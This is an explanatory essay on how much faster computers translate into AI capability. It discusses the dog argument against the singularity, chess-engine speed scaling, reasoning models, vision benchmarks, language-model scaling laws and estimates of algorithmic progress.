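In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) uses the dog to argue against the singularity, by which he means machines redesigning themselves so that their intelligence grows exponentially. He says a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a faster clock speed can replace them. In an extract from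 his book *2062* on the Indian news site Scroll.in, he adds that the dog has no complex language and would still dream of squirrels, only faster. Walsh expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he doubts the runaway growth.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answers Walsh point by point. He notes that most IQ tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would score higher. This is a weak reply, because a timed test rewards speed by design. His better argument is that Intel's 286, a processor from 1982, is too slow to recognise speech as someone talks, but a sufficiently fast version could. However, the faster chip would still need a program that recognises speech, and nobody has shown that a dog's brain contains anything that could play chess.

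Yampolskiy also suggests that a dog might learn to play a decent game if someone trained it for thousands of years, since its neural network resembles ours. He says the argument is speculation until researchers can test it on an accurate simulation of a dog. But training changes the connections in a brain, so the trained dog would differ from an ordinary one in more than speed. Vinge had allowed for this in an aside, saying that a dog's mind might do better if it were "cleverly rewired" first.

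In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thinks either kind could eventually build the other. A human-level mind running 10,000 times as fast could do centuries of AI research in a few weeks, and might discover how to make a better mind. A sped-up dog couldn't, because dogs can't do AI research at any speed. The dog argument is therefore much less convincing when the mind being sped up is already as capable as a good scientist.

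### Diminishing returns and the complexity brake

Walsh's next objection is that progress gets harder. AI systems often improve quickly at first and then hardly at all. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, total intelligence never more than doubles.

Yampolskiy replies that returns can diminish without the total ever reaching a limit. In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., each step is smaller than the last, but the sum eventually passes any number. This is correct, but the sum takes 12,367 steps to pass 10. If each step took a year, the lack of a limit would make no practical difference. His other reply, that a system may get better at finding improvements as it improves, is more relevant in practice.

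Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who disputed Kurzweil's schedule, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" in a 2011 article excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make the next advance. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow research on human cognition, which is extremely complicated, and they thought nobody could write the software for a singularity without understanding cognition deeply.

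AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen's argument into three routes to human-level software: understanding the brain, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that he gives no measurements, and without them it is hard to say that researchers won't succeed by a particular date, even if progress is slow and much work remains.

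The third route has gone much better than Allen expected. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, and the models acquire abilities that nobody designed and that researchers only partly understand. This method doesn't need a theory of the brain, so a complexity brake on brain science doesn't slow it much. It needs a lot of computing, however, so hardware matters more than Allen allowed.

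### Hard problems and faster computers

The work needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size that faster computers barely help. Suppose a method needs 2^n steps for a problem with n parts. A computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more parts in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Walsh argues that many problems will limit even a superhuman machine in this way, and that no amount of speed will solve problems that mathematicians have proved undecidable.

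The technology writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to AI itself. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers can design one only √2 times as intelligent as those makers. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so this process would not produce runaway growth in intelligence.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that Naam's AI could do better by copying itself. He also disputes the general argument, partly because results about complexity usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while an agent in the real world often needs only a good answer to a typical case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem. Yet programs have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities,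 and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Naam's own example was protein folding, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the structures of many proteins accurately without simulating all the physics.

Complexity also limits people, so a machine can beat our imperfect methods on a hard problem without solving it perfectly. Branwen makes a similar point about brains. A human has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, humans still reached the moon.

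Walsh anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that AI mostly relies on heuristics, which are rules that usually work, but says they have limits of their own. It is enough to reply, as Yampolskiy does, that a system can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems. Yampolskiy also suggests that quantum computers or more exotic machines might avoid computational limits, but quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems either, and nobody knows how to build the exotic machines.

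### What a chess engine gains from speed

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one ply (one move by one player) further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 35. Engines reduce this by skipping lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. With perfect move ordering, this classic method cuts the factor from 35 to about 6. Modern engines also skip moves that look bad but haven't been proven bad, which brings the factor down to around 2, so doubling an engine's speed lets it search roughly one ply deeper.

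Players measure strength with Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 200 means 76%. In 2016 the engine tester Andreas Strangmüller played Komodo 9.3, then one of the best engines, against itself with one side having twice as much time. Doubling the time on one processor has the same effect as doubling its speed. Each match had 3,000 games, and both sides' time doubled from one match to the next:

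| Starting time of the faster side | Rating gained from the doubling | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 144 | 70% |
| 40 seconds | 133 | 68% |
| 80 seconds | 112 | 66% |
| 160 seconds | 101 | 64% |
| 320 seconds | 93 | 63% |
| 640 seconds | 73 | 60% |
| 1,280 seconds | 59 | 58% |
| 2,560 seconds | 51 | 57% |

Eight doublings of speed add 766 points to the engine's rating, more than the gap between a strong club player and the world champion. But each doubling adds less than the one before, and the last adds about a third as much as the first. A new channel material that made chips ten times as fast would provide 3.3 more doublings. Starting from the speed in the table's last row, those would add less than 170 points.

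In the early 1980s, Joe Condon and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs found the same pattern when they tested their chess machine Belle at different search depths. Going from four ply to five added 335 points, while going from eight to nine added only 120.

Part of the decline comes from the way chess works. Strong players draw more often, and if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts think, no amount of extra skill can beat a nearly perfect opponent, so ratings stop rising. Mathematics and engineering don't have such an obvious ceiling, so returns to speed may diminish more slowly there than in chess.

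A modest advantage on each move can also decide nearly every match. Branwen compares Komodo's 2016 rating of 3,358 with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, the highest any human has reached. The gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The comparison is rough because engines and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions. If the ratings are comparable and Komodo's applies to the slowest games in the table, Komodo could run about 60 times slower and still play as well as Carlsen.

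A faster chess engine finds moves that a slower one would miss, so the sceptics are wrong if they mean that speed never improves the quality of an answer. They are right that speed does not give an engine abilities outside chess. Komodo running a million times as fast would still be unable to read a sentence, because it has no reading skill for the extra speed to improve.

### New programs on old computers

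In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. It was a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. In 2020 the astronomer Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, would reach Deep Blue's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994.

On this estimate, ordinary computers were fast enough to beat the world champion three years before the match and lacked only the program. Hippke estimated that better methods were equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more computing, or ten years of hardware progress. Today's chips may likewise be able to run much better AI software than anyone has written.

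Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that chess engines gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. The evidence was very noisy but consistent with hardware providing about half of that gain, which would be 25 points a year. If speed doubled every two years, each doubling would have added about 50 points, close to the bottom row of Strangmüller's table.

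The effects of hardware and software are hard to separate because each depends on the other. An engine written for a slow machine may use a fast one badly, and Hippke found that engines based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do. Fast computers also help programmers write better engines. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing thousands of games on a network of volunteers' computers, and keep it only if it wins more points. Many changes are worth only a few rating points, too few to notice by watching games. Without cheap computing to play all those games, the program that could have beaten Kasparov on a 1994 desktop would probably not exist.

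### Training against thinking in Hex

In 2021 Andy Jones measured how much computation during play a given amount of training can replace. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect their own two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and no draws, and a program can master a small board completely.

Jones trained neural networks in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. During play, the network suggests promising moves and a search looks ahead to check them, so Jones could vary the training and the search separately. He found that with each tenfold increase in training, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much searching, until it was barely searching.

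With a chip ten times as fast, developers can train a program ten times as much in the same time, which is worth a fifteenfold increase in search. The program can also search ten times as much, so the two gains together are worth 150 times the original search. The dog argument includes only the tenfold gain from running a finished mind faster and leaves out the gain from more training.

Developers also pay for training once, but they pay for search on every move. Training less and searching more makes sense if a program will play a handful of games, but extra training is much cheaper if it will play millions.

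The experiment also gives some support to Walsh's argument about complexity. Jones used boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and each added row required about seven times as much computing to reach perfect play, so the largest board takes more than 100,000 times as much as the smallest. AI chips have been getting about 1.41 times faster each year, and at that rate one extra row would take more than five years of progress. But in the range where the programs were still improving, a program with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of their games, so the faster player still had a large advantage.

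### Language models that think before answering

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. These steps can include trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. Developers train the model to do this by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers a computer can check. A faster chip lets the model write more steps in a given time, or work on several attempts at once.

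OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in September 2024. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose steadily each time thinking time was multiplied, so equal gains needed ever more computing. On a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Going from one attempt to 64 doubles the computing six times, so each doubling added an average of about 1.5 percentage points. The gain over GPT-4o was far larger, but it combined new training with longer thinking.

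More attempts help most when correct answers can be reliably identified. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a model real programming problems that came with automatic tests. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one solution passed the tests on 56% of them. Without automatic tests, the researchers had to choose between answers by voting or with a scoring model, and the benefit levelled off much earlier.

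A little probability explains both results. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, a hundred attempts have a 0.01% chance. If it is zero, as it is for a dog playing chess, no number of attempts will succeed.

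Checking along the way makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a proof requires 20 ideas in a row, and the model has a 10% chance of finding each one. Without checking along the way, it would need about 10^20 complete attempts to get all 20 right. If it can check each idea before moving on, it needs about 10 attempts for each, or 200 in total. Mathematics suits AI so well partly because proof-checking software can confirm each step, so the model can build on what it has already got right.

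In another 2024 paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues compared longer thinking with a larger model. On problems that the smaller model could sometimes solve, extra thinking let it outperform a model 14 times as large for the same total computing. On the hardest problems, extra thinking did very little, and the computing was better used to train a larger model. The comparison gives researchers a way to measure the dog argument's claim that more thinking hardly helps with problems far beyond a model's ability.

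Sometimes a capable model does badly because the software running it discards its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, although it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its scores tripled, without retraining or a faster chip, when OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and compressed it when it grew too long. Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. A faster chip would have helped little before the change, because the model would only have lost its reasoning sooner.

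### Thinking harder about a picture

Extra thinking has helped much less with vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must look at a group of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

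The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and groups of four closely related questions, they averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbols. A shortage of reasoning power is unlikely to explain the errors, since these models belong to the same generation of AI that proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

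A more likely explanation is that the information is missing before the reasoning starts. The model converts a picture into numbers and then reasons about those numbers. If the conversion loses the faint steam above one mug, thinking for longer won't recover it, whereas a person can look again. The 73% figure probably overstates how often vision fails in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly.

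*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can look at a scene several times, choosing where to look next based on what they have seen. One task is to count the separate regions in an image. Six leading models of the time ran at their highest effort settings. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task, while three people averaged 96.1%. Developers have released stronger models since the paper appeared in July, but maximum effort was not enough for these six to solve most of the problems.

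Giving models tools to inspect an image solves only part of the problem. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), a November test by Artificial Analysis, models could run code and examine scientific images closely before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. More capable models tended to use tools less. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show how any one model would have done with less inspection. But Artificial Analysis also found that models often misread images and answered incorrectly even after inspecting them at length.

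### How speed creates new skill

Faster chips can improve a model's skill as well as its speed, because developers also use them for training. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, began in 2017 with the rules of chess and random moves, and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After each batch of games, the training adjusted the network's connections so that it would predict good moves and results more accurately. AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after about four hours. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

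DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the training games. One chip would have needed about five years, and a person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need 5,000 years. Walsh is right that skill takes a great deal of experience, but a fast enough computer can get that experience in an afternoon, at least in chess. AlphaZero's training also answers Vinge's question about the dog. The games added up to skill because the network changed throughout, and even thousands of years of play would add up to very little for a player whose brain never changed.

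In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after they were trained to reason by trial and error. The trained models did better with one attempt, but given enough attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. The training had mostly made the models more likely to give good answers they could already produce. AlphaZero started with no chess skill, so its training must have done more than make existing skill more reliable. Whether a language model gains new skills or only becomes more reliable probably depends on how long the training lasts and how varied the problems are.

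Speed also lets developers try more ideas. They can train several versions of a model and keep the methods that work, much as Stockfish's developers do with changes to their engine. If a better way of processing images would solve the problem with the coffee mugs, faster chips would let researchers find it sooner, even though the chips wouldn't help current models see the steam.

Computing speed is easiest to turn into intelligence when the experience can come from a computer. AlphaZero could play millions of games because chess can be simulated exactly. Simulated patients can't fully stand in for real ones, and a drug trial that follows people for five years takes five years however fast the chips are. AI research is closer to chess, since most of its experiments are programs that finish sooner on a faster computer.

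## Training compute and the ability of language models

Doubling a chess engine's speed adds a measurable number of rating points. The closest equivalent for language models is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Together, these two quantities determine how much computing the training takes. Scaling laws were developers' first quantitative link between hardware and results, and much of their reason for buying so many chips.

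A scaling law predicts pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To calculate the loss of the resulting base model, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If three correct tokens got probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30)/3, or 1.46. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

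Many other skills help a language model predict text. For example, a model that can work out what a program does will predict the program's next line better than one that can't. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a very large amount of data.

### What ten times the compute does to loss

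In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. Two years later a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the avoidable loss. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 6ND operations in total.

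Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The team recommended splitting any increase in compute equally between size and data, so ten times the compute means √10, or about 3.2, times as much of each:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
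| 5.9 × 10^24 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 4% and raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so the improvements keep shrinking. A new channel material that made chips ten times as fast would move a developer down one row of this table.

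In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart in the paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. The DeepMind team traced the problem to fitting software that had stopped too early. The corrected formula shows the same pattern of diminishing returns, but its floor for the loss is 1.82 instead of 1.69, and ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.053 instead of 0.072.

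"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using most extra compute to train larger models, with only 1.8 times as much text for each tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind later revised this advice and trained Chinchilla, a smaller model, on more text. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times its size, with about the same compute. Research on how loss depends on compute therefore also produced an early example of a better model from the same hardware.

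Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla rule exactly, because it minimises the compute used in training and leaves out the compute used to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that, for this reason, frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the Chinchilla standard.

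### OpenAI's record of thirteen base models

AI companies usually keep their models' losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its code, which it had held out of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At these rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November, compared with roughly 0.07 in the previous three years. METR has since given a range of four to ten times for the acceleration, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan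 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

If compute grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, a scaling law predicts that each year's improvement will be smaller than the last. A burst of extra compute could explain the break in OpenAI's chart only if the company's pretraining compute had been growing slowly before 2026. For small changes, the fall in loss is proportional to the logarithm of the growth in compute, so a fall seven times as fast requires the old growth factor raised to the seventh power. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would have had to rise to 17-fold, while growth of fivefold a year would have had to rise to 78,000-fold, which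 is impossible. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show how fast compute was growing, and Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### A backlog, a faster pace or a quirk of measurement

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the break is mostly a backlog clearing. It was widely believed in the industry that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, its president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research in one go, and put its unused computing capacity to work in a few quick steps. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving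 it out.

The arithmetic fits this explanation. If the improvement attributed to the months since February actually took place over the whole period since late 2022, the average fall is about 0.047 a year. That is double the old rate, but it leaves no acceleration to explain.

Research itself may instead have become faster, because AI now does much of it. In that case, loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, whereas a backlog would run out and the fall should soon slow. OpenAI has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest release, so the fall hadn't stopped by November. Pachocki expects it to continue. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

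Measurement problems could also explain part of the break. OpenAI's held-out sample is small, and the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss if nobody corrects for it. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that newer models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Open models provide some evidence on Ord's point, as their losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rise and fall together.

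On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

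That supports gw's account of the flat years, which look like a problem particular to OpenAI. It also suggests that clearing OpenAI's backlog explains only part of the speedup, since Anthropic seems to have sped up a little without a backlog. Neither curve shows how much of the rest of the speedup came from AI doing research and how much from more hardware.

### The same loss and very different ability

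Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. The next stage is reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan made with OpenAI's own figures. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
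|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The frontier has been advancing by 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's version of the index, so if the two versions have similar scales, OpenAI gained about sixteen months of progress with almost no change in loss. Anthropic made a smaller gain with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

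Loss still matters. GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4o and no training in long reasoning, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. Better pretraining gives developers a stronger model to improve with reinforcement learning, and the result then depends a great deal on how well they do that.

The trends in loss and ability also changed at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the capability scores of OpenAI's models started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The loss of OpenAI's models was flat while their ability sped up. When their loss started falling quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching change.

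Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from this skill in 2024 and 2025 and then from better base models, its scores could have risen steadily throughout. The research note containing this hypothesis is of a type that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, though the hypothesis fits GPT-4o and o3 very well.

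Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the reasoning-model speedup in three of four measures. In the fourth, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so they have less opportunity to benefit from the kind of work that recent training rewards.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much of language models' progress is not reflected in their loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text written after its training ended, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's capability score from that loss and the release date.

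At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The sample is small, at nineteen models, and Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to the leading closed models.

Each of these two halves involves both methods and compute. Developers can lower a model's loss with cleaner data as well as with more chips, and reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing. Separating the effects of hardware from those of methods requires a different kind of study.

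### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute this year's methods need to match last year's result. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examined 231 models. The models had become both larger and more efficient over time, so comparing raw scores couldn't separate the two effects. The paper instead fitted a scaling law in which later models get more out of the same compute, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

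*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares this estimate with two others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 by tracking how fast the price of a given level of performance fell among open models, then dividing out the fall in hardware prices. These figures agree well, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a factor of 10 or more a year as possible.

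Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, faster than most of these estimates. According to CSAIL, MIT's computing laboratory, the same study of 231 models found that scaling up compute had improved performance more than new methods had, and that the relative contribution of methods had shrunk over time. Besiroglu, who co-led the study, thought that methods were still improving at a steady rate but that compute had grown faster.

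On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 operations each, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used much less than 10^26 operations. McCandlish attributes a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms, which can make a model more capable with the same computing resources or fewer, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

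A training run of 10^26 operations is small compared with both the trend in training compute and the hardware that companies now have. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A model that followed the trend of fivefold growth per year for three years after that would have used 125 times as much, or 2.5 × 10^27. Most of the new Claude models used less than 10^26, a twenty-fifth of that amount. About 32,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in three months at 40% of their peak speed, and several companies have far more chips than this.

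The word "most" matters because Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov observes in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. That LessWrong post reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low merely because that stage of training was left out. The disclosure shows that a company can reach the frontier without following the compute trend on every model, but not that Anthropic's best model took little compute to train.

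### A training contest on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what training methods alone can achieve by keeping the hardware fixed. Anyone can compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The starting point was the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with 124 million parameters.

METR (2026) classified all 77 records that contestants set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time on the same eight chips fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. AI chip speed has recently grown 1.41-fold a year, and at that rate hardware improvements would take about ten years to produce the same speedup.

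Most of the speedup came from existing work. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. One contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released software tool. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast. Four of the later records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

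The contest did produce at least one important invention: Muon, a new way of calculating how to adjust a model's parameters after each batch of text. Muon set the third record, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

The 31-fold figure exaggerates how fast methods were improving overall. The early records largely used methods that leading laboratories already knew. Contestants could tune everything for one target, and the figure leaves out the ideas that failed. Some of the gain also came from getting the chips to do more operations per second, not from reducing the number of operations. In two analyses that start from GPT-2's original training, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Parker Whitfill, in one of them, estimates a total speedup of 707 times on fixed hardware. Seven years at 1.65-fold comes to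 about 33, so better use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of roughly 20.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Patel and Han ran a more controlled experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different pairings, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because the data differed, which made the losses incomparable.

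Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while later collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to keep the most useful pages. The two gains were nearly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold reduction over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

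Set beside the other estimates, this is low:

| Estimate | Scale of the models | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT analyses | Small | 1.6 to 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small | 1.9-fold |
| Epoch AI's 231 models | Mixed | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach's price data | Mostly large | 3-fold |
| Amodei's guess | Frontier | 4-fold |

The methods behind these numbers differ too much for the table to prove anything, but the pattern matches an experimental result from 2025. Gundlach and colleagues retrained models with and without innovations from 2012 to 2023. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient over that period, but in small models the innovations they could account for gave less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the missing gain appeared only when they compared how older and newer designs improved with scale, and much of it came from the switch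 to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach compares this to dark energy, the unseen force that drives the expansion of the universe, because its influence grows with scale.

Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^(−p) with an old method and as C^(−q) with a new one, where C is the compute and q is larger than p. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(q/p − 1). If q is 20% larger than p, the new method's advantage grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, with every tenfold increase in compute. Across five orders of magnitude it grows tenfold, so a method that looks useless in a small experiment can be very useful in a frontier run.

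This makes it hard to separate gains from better algorithms from gains from more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save 10% of the compute in a training run of 10^20 operations and make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Researchers who discovered it at the small scale and measured it at the large one would record a fourfold algorithmic gain, most of which depended on having more hardware.

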